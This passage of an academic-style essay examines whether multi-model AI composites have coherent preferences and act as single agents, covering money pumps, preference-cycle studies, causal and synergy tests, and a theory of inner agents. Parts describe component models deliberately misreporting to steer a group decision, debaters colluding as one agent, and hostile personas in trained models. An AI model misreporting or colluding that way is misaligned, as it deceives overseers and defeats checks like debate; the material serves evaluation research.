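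Money-pump arguments try to fill this gap, and they need premises about how a rational agent chooses. The most contested one appears in the pump that Gustafsson built for completeness. Suppose that a chooser starts with a full release and can't rank it against a trial, whether or not a few dollars change hands. The offers end once it accepts one:

1. Keep the full release and pay $1.
2. Keep the full release and pay $2.
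3. Switch to a trial for free.
4. Switch to a trial and pay $1.

At the last offer, the chooser might accept or refuse, since it can't rank the two results. At the third, refusing could therefore lead to a trial that costs $1 and can't lead to anything the chooser prefers to a free trial, so a cautious chooser accepts. At the second, it compares a full release that costs $2 with a trial, and again might accept or refuse. At the first, refusing could lead to a loss of $2 and can't lead to anything it prefers to losing $1, so it pays $1 to keep a plan it already had.

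This reasoning assumes that a choice should depend only on the options still open, a principle that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. A chooser that remembers turning down a free trial would never pay $1 for one at the last offer, and the argument then fails. Gustafsson regards such memories as sunk costs that should not influence a rational agent. Thornley thinks that an agent with incomplete preferences has good reason to use them, because it would use them only to choose between options it couldn't rank anyway. An agent with cyclic preferences can't avoid exploitation so easily. To get through the Upfront Money Pump without paying, the majority committee would at some point have to refuse a result that most of its models prefer.

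Whether a composite satisfies the principle depends on its design. A system that handles each offer in a new conversation, with no record of the others, satisfies it automatically. Adding a log of rejected offers can remove this weakness without changing any component's preferences.

The other premises are also open to dispute. One is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free. Another is that rational preferences must be safe in every possible situation, however unlikely. Gustafsson says the arguments aren't meant to show that cyclic preferences usually do harm. And because completeness is a premise of the arguments for the other three axioms, anyone who rejects the pump for completeness can resist those arguments too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also argues that coherence arguments are weaker than much of the alignment literature supposed.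 It adds that, for an agent with limited computing power, the drawbacks of maximising expected utility can outweigh the benefits.

None of this excuses the majority committee. The dispute is about gaps, and the case against cycles is much stronger.

### What tests on language models have found

No published study seems to have offered a sequence of trades like these to a language model or to a team. The closest evidence, from separate choices between pairs of options, is mixed.

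*Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger models violate transitivity less often. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which covered seven models and four topics, a single ranking for each model and topic predicted an average of 94% of the choices held out for testing. But that paper's title also points to a gap between the models' fitted utilities and their behaviour, so a ranking that predicts these choices may not predict what a model will do when a choice has consequences.

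Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked more closely at the exceptions. They asked seven open models to compare every pair among 50 items on each of four topics, using four wordings and both orders. If a model has one ranking plus random noise, and it picks A over B and B over C more often than not, it should pick A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. The models broke this rule more than noise could explain in nearly all cases, and they still did so when the wording and order stayed fixed. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

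A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking. This resembles the release committee, whose cycle comes from three models that each have consistent preferences. The effective number of rankings varied widely. On the car dilemmas, it was about five for DeepSeek-R1 14B and one for Gemma 4 31B. The mixture describes the choices but does not show that the network contains separate voters.

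Pooling a model's answers across runs can also hide cycles within individual runs. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports that pooling a model's answers produced a consistent ranking that matched none of the individual sets of choices. An assessor should therefore check each run for cycles before pooling the answers.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) constructed bets against GPT-OSS-120B's probability forecasts of share prices that guaranteed a profit averaging about 0.2% of the amount staked.

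### A test for a real composite

The following procedure puts these ideas in the order an assessor would use them. The tests should run on the whole system, with the same memory and tools it will have when deployed.

1. Make the choices count. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models perform the tasks that they chose, so that the answers were more than statements. For a release committee, the chosen plan should take effect in a test environment, and the fees should come out of a budget that it needs.
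2. Run a control. Offer the committee its current plan for $1. If it accepts, it is misreading the offers or choosing at random, and the later results will mean little until someone fixes that.
3. Map the preferences. Start from each plan in turn and offer each of the others, which takes six offers for three plans. Repeat any refusal with a small bonus attached. If a bonus tips the choice in both directions, the committee is close to indifferent. If it tips neither, there is a gap.
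4. Test each cycle in both directions, charging a small fee for each swap. Begin without notice, then announce all the offers, then try the Upfront Money Pump.
5. Test each gap by offering B for A, followed by A− or A+. Do this without notice, with certain notice, and with notice that the second offer has a 50% chance of coming. Then try the four offers of the pump for completeness.
6. Let an adversary search for sequences that the assessor has not thought of. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes this for probabilities, with a program that looks for bets that guarantee a loss, and the same approach suits trades.

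The answer format matters at the third step. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models and found that forcing a choice between two options hides indifference and uncertainty. When models could give a neutral answer while stating their values in the abstract, those values better predicted their forced choices in concrete scenarios. But when the scenarios also allowed neutral answers, many models chose them consistently. It is best to run both formats and treat a preference as real only if it appears in both.

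Each sequence needs repeating, because a committee can complete a cycle by chance. A committee that accepted each offer on a coin toss would complete a three-trade cycle one time in eight. It would have less than a 1% chance of completing seven or more cycles in 20 runs, so seven completed cycles are good evidence that the committee is not deciding by coin toss. The tests also need repeating after any change to the models or prompts, since *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results depend on the prompt, the model version and the subject.

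An assessor can compare the severity of failures with the money pump index, which averages the cost of the cycles in a set of purchases. In an example from *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026), a buyer pays 11 for one basket of goods when a second would have cost 8. At other prices, the buyer pays 9 for the second basket when the first would have cost 7. A trader who bought the cheaper basket each time and sold the buyer the more expensive one could make 3 + 2 = 5. That is a quarter of the 20 that the buyer spent, a much more severe failure than a cycle that costs 0.1% of the budget.

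The failures call for different repairs:

| What the composite does | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Pays its way round a cycle, but only without notice | cyclic preferences that foresight conceals | keep a log and refuse to buy back an earlier plan at a loss |
| Pays in the Upfront Money Pump | cyclic preferences | change the aggregation rule |
| Swaps A for B and then accepts A− | it fills gaps at random and forgets what it gave up | record rejected and surrendered options, and exclude anything worse |
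| Keeps A when nobody has mentioned A+ | lack of information | none, unless such offers are common |
| Keeps A although it knows that A+ will follow | components veto each step separately | let them vote on whole sequences |
| Pays in the pump for completeness | it judges each offer without regard to earlier ones | apply the Caprice Rule to the full list of offers |

The log of each component's votes helps show why the composite can be exploited. If every model is consistent and only the committee's choices form a cycle, the cause is the voting rule, so replacing a model may not help. If one model's own choices form a cycle, a veto no longer guarantees safety, because that model can approve every step of a losing sequence if the other models are also willing to approve it.

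## Testing whether a composite acts as one agent

The trades in the last section show whether an outsider can exploit a composite, but not whether the composite pursues a goal, which matters for predicting what it will do in new circumstances.

Philosophers worked out conditions for agency in companies, courts and states before researchers turned them into tests for AI. The best-known conditions come from List and Pettit's 2011 book *Group Agency*, and List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, applies them to AI systems. An agent has:

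- states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs
- states that motivate it, which serve as its goals
- the capacity to act on its environment in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets all three conditions. The release committee could meet them too. Its pooled probability of a flaw represents the state of the software, its utilities rank the outcomes, and its script can release the software or hold it back.

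List argues that some groups really are agents. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as profit-maximisers, and scholars of international relations explain what states do by treating them as players in a game. If nobody can explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, that gives us a provisional reason to believe it is one. The argument doesn't cover pedestrians who happen to share a street, or workers on strike, because the individuals' own choices explain what they do together. Disagreement among members doesn't count against a group being an agent, as long as its behaviour still can't be explained without treating it as one.

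This resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that something is an agent if we can usefully and extensively predict it by treating it as one. But for List, successful prediction is only evidence that the three conditions hold. An assessor with access to a composite's logs can also look for the beliefs and goals directly.

List describes group agents as AI systems that run on people instead of electronics. The comparison has a limit, because a group's members make up the group, while an AI system's designers create it without being part of it. A composite built from several models is closer to a group in this respect. Its components' outputs determine its decisions, so the theorems about combining judgments apply to it directly.

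### Whether a group agent has to be rational

List and Pettit expect an agent's attitudes to be consistent. Because of the discursive dilemma, they conclude that a group agent can't adopt the majority view on every question. In *Must Group Agents Be Rational?*, a critical notice of their book, Sugden (2012) asks whether this demand for rationality is justified.

One can accept the theorems and still deny that a group's positions must be consistent. Governments and firms often hold inconsistent positions, yet people still use their goals to explain and predict what they do. Perhaps the standard of rationality for individuals doesn't apply to groups. When the release committee judges the software secure and well tested but votes against releasing it, the contradiction doesn't make its decision unclear or hard to predict.

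An agent may need some consistency to act effectively. List claims that groups and AI systems both have to satisfy certain rationality conditions to function well. For example, if one program reads the committee's judgments on the premises and tells customers that a release is coming, while another reads the committee's vote on release and blocks it, the system works against itself. But a contradiction that nothing depends on does little damage, so it seems better to measure how much inconsistency worsens predictions than to require perfect consistency for agency.

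### Explaining a group through its members

Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, accepts the theorems but rejects the conclusion that any group is really an agent. List and Pettit argue that when a group's judgments differ from its members', only the group itself can explain the group's judgments. Moen appeals to a principle they also accept, that we should attribute no more of a mind to a system than we need to explain its behaviour. Moen argues that the members' choices are enough to explain the group's judgments, because someone decides which questions go to a vote and voters can misreport their judgments.

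In the release committee's dilemma, Model 2 accepts only that the software is secure, and Model 3 accepts only that it is well tested. Suppose both will misreport when it helps them. The result then depends on what they care about:

| Models 2 and 3 care most about | Premise-based vote | Conclusion-based vote |
|---|---|---|
| the premise that each accepts | release | release |
| the decision on release | hold back | hold back |

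If the models care about their premises, they vote honestly in the premise-based procedure. In the conclusion-based procedure they vote for release, because this commits the committee to both premises. If they care about the decision, they vote honestly in the conclusion-based procedure and dishonestly in the premise-based one. The outcome depends on the models' priorities, whichever procedure is used.

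Moen also describes a case where treating the group as one agent is misleading. Suppose all three models know that the software is secure, but Models 2 and 3 want to hold it back, so they report that it is insecure. The committee then declares it insecure. Someone who treated the committee as one agent would look for a fault in how it processes evidence and find none, because only the members' motives explain the error.

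This is a good reason to keep logs of each component's reports, but the general argument has two weaknesses. Moen infers the members' priorities from the outcome, so the explanation would fit either result. It can be tested against a single-agent explanation only if someone measures the priorities beforehand. The argument also relies on members acting strategically. Moen uses their strategic behavior to answer List and Pettit's comparison of group members with neurons, which have no strategies. A model that reports flaws without regard to the final decision is more like a neuron, so the argument is weaker for a composite made of such models.

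Moen also grants that treating a group as an agent can be a useful fiction for predicting its behaviour. An assessor can therefore test how well a single-agent model predicts the group's behaviour without deciding whether the group is really an agent.

### A causal test

Jørgensen and colleagues turn that question into a formal test. They compare a detailed model of the components with a simple model of a single agent, and require the two to agree about what happens after someone intervenes in the system. The test has four steps, which the release committee can illustrate:

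1. Model the components. The detailed model covers events, such as reports and decisions, and also the rules that produce them, such as each component's policy. A policy may depend on other rules, as when a component chooses the best response to the others' policies. Suppose the three models put the chance of a flaw at 10%, 20% and 30%, and a coordinator averages these figures and releases the software if the result is below 25%.
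2. Propose a single-agent model. Here it is one decision-maker that puts the chance of a flaw at 20%, gains 10 from releasing good software and loses 30 from releasing bad software.
3. Map interventions on the parts to interventions on the whole. If someone gives the third model evidence that raises its estimate to 60%, the average rises to 30%. The corresponding intervention raises the single agent's estimate to 30%.
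4. Check that the predictions match. The coordinator now holds the software back, and so does the single agent. The two models must agree for every intervention that the mapping covers, and also when nobody intervenes.

If the outcomes are random, their probabilities have to match:

P(τ(V)) after intervention y = P(V*) after intervention ω(y)

V stands for the events in the detailed model and V* for those in the single-agent model. The function τ translates events from one to the other, and ω does the same for interventions.

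The hypothesis being tested includes the mapping from the models' estimates to the composite's estimate. Suppose the models vote instead, each favouring release if its own estimate is below 25%. The new evidence then changes no votes, because the third model already opposed release. The median estimate stays at 20%, so a mapping based on the median predicts the decision correctly, while one based on the average does not.

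Jørgensen and colleagues leave the choice of reasonable mappings open, to be made for each application. But a flexible enough mapping could make a single-agent model fit almost any behaviour, so an assessor should choose the mapping using some interventions and test it on others.

### Excluding trivial agents

The test also has to exclude trivial agents, such as the stone with its constant utility function. Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two sets of circumstances. Reacting to an observation isn't enough, because a fixed policy can include reactions. A committee that would hold software back whenever a scanner raised an alarm, however much the delay cost, has a fixed policy.

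An assessor can check this by changing the stakes. If releasing sound software gains 10 and releasing flawed software loses 30, the single agent releases software that has a 20% chance of a flaw. If the loss rises to 90, the expected utility of releasing is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10, so the agent should hold back. A committee that still releases the software isn't pursuing the proposed goal.

The condition excludes the stone, but not every empty explanation. If a system's policy changes erratically, a constant utility function "explains" each change, because every policy is equally good under it. The assessor should therefore also require the proposed goal to favour some choices over others.

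Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a composite can't be a non-trivial agent, whatever goal anyone proposes. The result holds when the components behind the composite's decision have fixed policies, the single-agent model preserves every distinction in what the decision-maker observes, and every intervention in that model corresponds to a possible intervention on the components. The proof takes any two sets of circumstances for the single agent and recreates them for the components. The components respond to the same observations in the same way in both, so the composite does too.

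The condition about observations matters because a coarse description can make fixed rules look adaptive. Suppose the components hold software back after a red alarm and release it after a yellow one, but the single-agent model records only "alarm". If the share of red alarms rises, the composite will seem to grow more cautious, although no component has changed its policy.

To apply the theorem to a language model, the assessor must decide what counts as part of the policy. If the whole prompt counts as an observation, a model with frozen weights has a fixed policy. But if the assessor treats the prompt's description of the stakes as part of the circumstances, the policy can change with that description, and the theorem no longer applies.

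### A goal that no component has

The actor-critic method shows why it isn't enough for an assessor to examine each component's goal. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a one-decision version, the critic and actor together behave exactly like a single agent that maximises the reward.

Suppose the actor can wait or move. Waiting leads to a room called East with probability 0.2, and moving leads there with probability 0.7. Otherwise the system ends up in West. A reward follows with probability 0.9 in East and 0.1 in West. An accurate critic rates waiting at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 and moving at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, so the actor moves.

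Swapping the two rooms' rewards changes the critic's ratings to 0.74 for waiting and 0.34 for moving, so the actor waits. A single agent that maximised the reward would make the same choices, whatever the probabilities.

The proof explains how a system can have an incentive that its components seem to lack. A standard way of reading incentives from a causal diagram suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has any reason to influence which room the system ends up in, but the single-agent model shows that the system as a whole does. An assessor who checked the two components separately could miss this incentive.

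The result assumes that the critic predicts rewards perfectly, but a real critic has to learn them and makes mistakes. The single-agent model also has no counterpart to the critic, so it does not predict what happens when someone tampers with the critic. If someone forces the critic to rate waiting highest, the actor will wait even when moving would bring more reward.

Giving every component the same goal is not enough to make a composite act as one agent or pursue that goal effectively. Suppose two teams each choose between an old and a new data format. Each gains 1 if both use the old format, 2 if both use the new one, and nothing if their formats differ. A single agent would choose the new format for both, but two separate teams can stay with the old one because neither gains by switching alone. They would act as one agent if each assumed that the other would match its choice.

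### Countries as agents

An exact match is too much to expect from most real systems, so Jørgensen and colleagues also tested how well a single-agent model works as an approximation. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen's utility is

U = aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is the pollution from the citizen's own country, Q is the total from all five, and a, b and d vary between citizens. The interventions lower the value of a for individual citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

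The detailed model calculates an equilibrium among all the citizens. The simpler model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences, then tested it on 500 others. As a baseline, they always predicted the pollution levels that would occur without any intervention.

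| Voting mechanism | Error of single-agent models | Error of baseline | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism chooses the pollution level that maximises the citizens' total utility and uses payments to make honest reporting worthwhile. The sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as the country's assumed utility, so the country is a single agent by design. The 95.0% result therefore mainly confirms that the network can learn a mapping that is known to exist.

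The result for the median vote is more informative, because the design doesn't guarantee that a country will behave as if it had such a utility function. The single-agent model still removes most of the error, which suggests that a voting committee can be highly predictable as one agent even if it doesn't maximise its members' total utility.

Under the random dictator, a lottery in each round picks one citizen to decide for each country. The single-agent model does worse than the baseline, but both have large errors, probably because neither can predict whom the lottery will choose. Each country does exactly what its dictator wants in any one round, but it has no goal that lasts from one round to the next. A permanent dictator would make the country easy to model as one agent.

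The simulation doesn't show how well the method works for real teams. The simulated citizens respond perfectly to one another, and the researchers knew the form of their utilities. Neither is true of language models. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss teams of language models but don't test any. One use they suggest is checking debates between AI systems. Debate is a safety technique that relies on the debaters opposing each other, and it could fail if they behaved like one agent with a goal other than truthful argument.

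### Measuring coordination in teams

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested teams of language models by looking for information that the agents carry only in combination, rather than by proposing a goal.

In the game, each of ten agents names a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how many of them there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose the target is 54 and every agent names 5. The total is too low, so they all switch to 6, which makes it too high, and they could go back and forth forever. To reach 54, they must name different numbers, such as four agents naming 6 and the other six naming 5.

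Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a persona with an age, an occupation, personality traits and values. In the third, the agents received the rules, personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

The central measure is synergy, meaning information that two or more sources provide together but not separately. For example, suppose the group's total will be too high next round if and only if exactly one of two agents has just raised its number. Knowing what one agent did doesn't help predict whether the total will be too high unless you also know what the other did.

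One of Riedl's tests measures synergy between pairs of agents in predicting what the pair will do next. Another asks whether the group's error, the difference between its total and the target, predicts its own next value better than the agents do separately:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here V is the group's error, Xₖ is agent k's number relative to an equal share of the target, and I measures how much information one quantity gives about another. A positive S is evidence of synergy, but a negative S doesn't rule it out, because the formula subtracts information that agents share more than once. Another test measures how well three agents together predict the group's next error and checks whether they do better than the best pair among them.

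Chance can produce apparent synergy in such short games, so Riedl compared the results with data in which the agents' identities or the timing of their moves had been shuffled.

Both synergy tests gave positive results in all three conditions when the groups were taken together. But on the test of the group's error, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed at the 5% significance level, no more than chance would produce. The method can help compare types of team, but a developer couldn't rely on it to classify a particular team.

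The instruction to think about the others had a clearer effect. Sets of three agents carried significant information about the group's next error only when the agents received this instruction. More of these groups also contained agents with lasting differences in behaviour, such as one that regularly named higher numbers than the rest. However, three agents predicted the error no better than the best pair did, so the coordination seems to have been agreement between pairs rather than a more complex pattern.

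Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a collection of agents into an integrated group. The data support a change in how the agents coordinate, but the success rate didn't differ significantly between the conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy (information that several agents share) predicted success on its own, but groups with both did better. The instruction's estimated effect on performance through increased synergy fell just short of significance.

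The other models, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, gave broadly similar results, although Qwen3 agents sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly about one another. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept overshooting the target. All of these models are old by late-2026 standards, and the study used only one game.

Synergy and agency are different properties. Riedl notes that synergy can arise in very simple systems and does not imply sophisticated thought. A composite can also act as one agent without any synergy. For example, if one component makes every decision, a single-agent model predicts the composite perfectly, even though the other components add no information.

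### Whether the goal is in the system or the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can objectively measure whether a system has a goal. In their view, attempts to measure this show only how well a particular formal model fits the system.

A mouse that runs towards a piece of cheese, for example, might want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and all three goals explain what it does. More observations could exclude some of these goals, but others that differ in finer details would always remain. Behaviour also depends on what an agent is able to do. If a maze contains no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese may wander just like one that doesn't.

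The problem is harder when agents interact. If two mice compete and one moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, an observer has to model what each mouse believes about the other, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about language models, because raw weights are especially hard to interpret and researchers more often study a network's activity as it processes an input.

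The argument weakens the causal test less than it might seem to, because Jørgensen and colleagues define collective agency by successful prediction and so don't need a composite to have one true goal. The observer chooses which goal to propose, but it is a matter of fact whether that goal predicts the effects of a new intervention.

The objection about detail limits what an assessor can conclude. A release committee that always meets its deadlines might be trying to be punctual or to avoid blame for delays. To find out which, the assessor could announce that another department will take the blame for the next delay and see whether the committee still hurries. Other goals will fit the results equally well, so a report that attributes a goal to a composite should also list the circumstances the assessor tested.

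Rajcic and Søgaard would rather place agents in realistic simulations and observe their behavior, such as their persistence and response to norms, without first assuming any goals. They acknowledge that people may use the systems differently in future, which would make today's simulations less relevant. They also accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

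### Choosing a test

| Test | What it needs | What it can rule out | Use on language-model teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and Pettit's conditions | knowledge of how the system stores beliefs and goals and acts on them | agency in systems that have no goals or can't act | a checklist, with no experimental procedure |
| Causal test | a model of the components and the ability to intervene on them | a specific proposed goal, or any non-trivial agency if the theorem's conditions hold | discussed but not tried |
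| Riedl's synergy test | numerical records of each agent's actions over many rounds | an explanation of the team's patterns by chance or separate habits | one guessing game with five models |
| Simulation without assumed goals | a realistic test environment | specific behaviour, but only in the situations simulated | proposed but not tried |

The causal test is the best choice for the release committee because its predictions can be proved wrong and the committee's developers can change the information each component receives. The developers can start without a complete causal model. They can vary the harm from a bad release, the loss from delay and the evidence given to each model, then fit a single-agent model to half of the results and use it to predict the rest.

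The single-agent model should be tested against two alternatives. One predicts that the committee will do what it did before the change, like the baseline in the pollution study. The other predicts each component's report separately and applies the known aggregation rule. If the single-agent model is about as accurate as this more detailed alternative, the developers can use it to predict the committee's behaviour. If it is much less accurate, its errors may show where the components conflict, and the developers can look for the reason in the logs of the components' reports.

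## Analysing a single neural network as a group of agents

The release committee's developers know its components and can test them one at a time. A single network has no such list of parts, but it can still seem to pursue several aims at once. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit suggests thinking of an AI as composed of "smaller AIs", one oriented towards helping the user and another towards avoiding harm. Lee and colleagues turn this picture into a mathematical theory, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Richard Ngo, one of Lee's two co-authors, thinks existing theories of agency give a poor account of how agents merge with, threaten and model one another.

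### Inner agents as probability distributions

Suppose one of the committee's models is about to recommend a trial, a full release or holding back. In this theory, an inner agent is a probability distribution over such outcomes. One inner agent might give these three probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. Its utility for each outcome is the natural logarithm of that probability, so it values a trial at −0.11, a full release at −2.66 and holding back at −3.51. The network's output is the logarithmic pool of all its inner agents.

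Lee and colleagues base these choices on how networks learn and produce output. Training on text adjusts a network to give the words in its training data a high log-probability, so they treat log-probability as the utility the network learns to maximise. The network's last layer gives each possible outcome a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and rescaling the results to sum to one. If each score is a sum of contributions from several parts, softmax turns the sum into a product, which is a logarithmic pool. Applying softmax to a weighted sum of the inner agents' utilities, the kind of sum in Harsanyi's theorem, gives the same pool.

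They also draw on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent predicts the outcomes it favours and acts to make those predictions come true.

### When every inner agent gains

Joining a pool benefits an inner agent if its expected utility is higher under the pool P than under its own distribution Pᵢ. Lee and colleagues call the difference the welfare gap:

Δᵢ = Σ P(x) ln Pᵢ(x) − Σ Pᵢ(x) ln Pᵢ(x)

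Suppose a second inner agent also favours a trial but reverses the other two probabilities. With equal weights, both gain from the logarithmic pool and lose from the linear pool:

| | Trial | Full release | Hold back | Welfare gap for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner agent 1 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | |
| Inner agent 2 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.07 | |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.908 | 0.046 | 0.046 | +0.006 |
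| Linear pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.017 |

The gaps are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. For agent 1, the logarithmic pool lowers the probability of a full release by 0.024. About 0.008 of this goes to a trial, which agent 1 likes much better than a full release, adding 0.019 to its expected utility. The other 0.016 goes to holding back, which it likes slightly less than a full release, subtracting 0.014. The linear pool only moves probability to options agent 1 likes less.

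When there are only two outcomes, pooling two inner agents that assign them different probabilities cannot benefit one agent without harming the other. An agent gains only if the pool gives its favoured outcome a higher probability than the agent does, and the pooled probability always lies between the two agents' own. For example, if the agents give a trial probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the pool gives it 0.79. The more moderate agent gains 0.08 and the more extreme one loses 0.25. If the agents favour opposite outcomes, both lose.

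The linear pool fails for any number of outcomes. The welfare gap can also be written as

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ)

where H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL is a measure of how far the pool is from the agent's distribution, which is never negative. An average of different distributions has more entropy than they have on average. The weighted average of the gaps is therefore negative, and at least one agent must lose.

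When there are three or more outcomes, Lee and colleagues construct groups in which everyone gains from the logarithmic pool. As in the table, the agents are all nearly certain of the same outcome, and each gives a small probability to a private alternative that the others consider far less likely. Pooling almost eliminates the private alternatives and raises the probability of the shared favourite. This works for any weights, as long as no agent has all of it.

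For some groups of inner agents, no choice of weights lets every agent gain from pooling. Suppose there are three outcomes, and three agents each give 98% to a different one and 1% to each of the others. An agent gains only if the pool gives its favourite outcome more than 98%, and at most one outcome can have a probability that high.

### Splitting inner agents and making near-copies

An inner agent can itself be a pool of smaller agents. Replacing an agent with smaller agents whose pool is equivalent to it leaves the network's output unchanged, but the smaller agents don't necessarily benefit whenever the original agent does.

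In the example, agent 1 is also the equal-weight pool of two parts, (0.961, 0.007, 0.032) and (0.552, 0.429, 0.018). Agent 1 gains 0.006 from joining agent 2, but its first part loses about 0.24 because the network now recommends a full release more often than that part would. Lee and colleagues prove that any group in which everyone gains can be split this way so that some part loses. An assessor who found that all of a network's inner agents gained would therefore know little about the agents inside those inner agents.

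Lee and colleagues prove that copying the network's output several times and changing each copy slightly generally fails to guarantee a gain for every agent. For very small changes, the agents' gains and losses cancel in the weighted average, so if any agent gains, another loses.

Their theorem doesn't apply if every agent's changes are uncorrelated with the log-probabilities of the pool, and this exception matters more than their summary suggests. It covers the example above, because the agents disagree only about two outcomes to which the pool assigns equal probability. The near-copies (0.907, 0.051, 0.042) and (0.907, 0.042, 0.051) produce the same pool as before, and each still gains about 0.0003.

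### Helpful and hostile personas

Some users report that a language model trained to be helpful becomes easier to prompt into hostility. They call this the Waluigi effect, after the villainous counterpart of the video-game character Luigi. Lee and colleagues offer an explanation in which the inner agents stay fixed and training changes only their weights, which sum to 1.

Suppose a helpful inner agent gives a helpful answer a probability of 0.9, a hostile one gives it 0.1, and a neutral one gives it 0.5. Training then raises the helpful agent's weight from 0.5 to 0.6:

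| | Helpful weight | Hostile weight | Neutral weight | Chance of a helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 71% |
| After, if the output may change | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 75% |
| After, if the output must stay the same | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 71% |

In the last row, the hostile agent's weight has to double to cancel the helpful agent's increase.

The general theorem describes each inner agent by its profile vᵢ, its log-probabilities minus their average under the pool. Two profiles are opposed if their product ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ = Σ P(x) vᵢ(x) vⱼ(x) is negative. Suppose training raises the helpful agent's weight by δ and changes the network's log-probabilities by at most ε. Then, apart from a small approximation error,

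Σ (weight gained by opposed agent i) × |⟨vᵢ, v_H⟩| ≥ δ‖v_H‖² − ε‖v_H‖ − Σ (weight lost by other agent j) × ⟨vⱼ, v_H⟩

where v_H is the helpful agent's profile and ‖v_H‖ is its size.

The right-hand side is positive only if the output changes less than the increase in the helpful agent's weight would change it alone, and if similar agents don't lose much weight. If training increases the helpful agent's weight but the output hardly changes, something else must have cancelled the effect. Lee and colleagues justify the limit on change by noting that developers often penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour. But if the limit is loose enough to let the model become more helpful, as in the table's second row, the theorem no longer implies that any hostile agent gains weight.

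The paper also describes an impossible special case, in which only one inner agent opposes the helpful one and none of the others loses weight. It concludes that the hostile agent must gain weight if the output changes little enough. But the weights sum to 1, so the hostile agent would have to lose weight for the helpful one to gain it. The argument works only if there are neutral agents that can give up weight, as in the table.

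A further theorem implies that bringing out a hostile persona and then suppressing it can reduce the probability of a harmful outcome more than only reinforcing the helpful persona. The proof treats each persona as a direction in which training can adjust the output. A new hostile persona adds a direction, so the best adjustment of a given size can lower the probability further. For example, if the harmful outcome has a probability of 20%, a small adjustment might lower it to 17.6% without the new direction and to 17.0% with it.

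The theorem requires the new profile to contain a component that the existing profiles can't reproduce, and that component must be correlated with the harm. Both conditions appear in the appendix but not in the main statement of the theorem. The proof also doesn't count the change needed to bring out the hostile persona, since the limit on change covers only the suppression. The new profile doesn't have to be hostile, because a new helpful profile that lowered the probability of harm would work as well.

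The paper contains no experiments, and its evidence for the Waluigi effect comes mostly from blog and forum posts. Lee and colleagues call their analysis a theoretical baseline and say the persona names are heuristic. The theorem about suppression isn't a good reason to train hostility into a real model.

### Whether predicting an outcome means favouring it

Someone who is ill can want to recover but expect not to. The theory can't describe such a person because it defines utility as log-probability.

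Some of the main results depend on that definition. Lee and colleagues begin with a more general version, in which utility can differ from log-probability. In that version, two inner agents can both gain from pooling even when there are only two outcomes. Suppose one agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to the software being released but wants it held back, while the other assigns 0.1 to a release but wants one. Their pool assigns 0.5 to each outcome, so the probability of each agent's preferred outcome rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

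Training doesn't fully justify the definition either. During training on text, people have already written the words, and the network scores best by matching how often each word occurs. If 60% of the texts continue one way and 40% another, the best prediction gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The welfare gap instead measures an agent's utility on outcomes that the pool produces, so an agent with those probabilities would gain 0.16 nats if the network always chose the likelier outcome. Reinforcement learning, which developers use after this stage, rewards results instead of accurate prediction.

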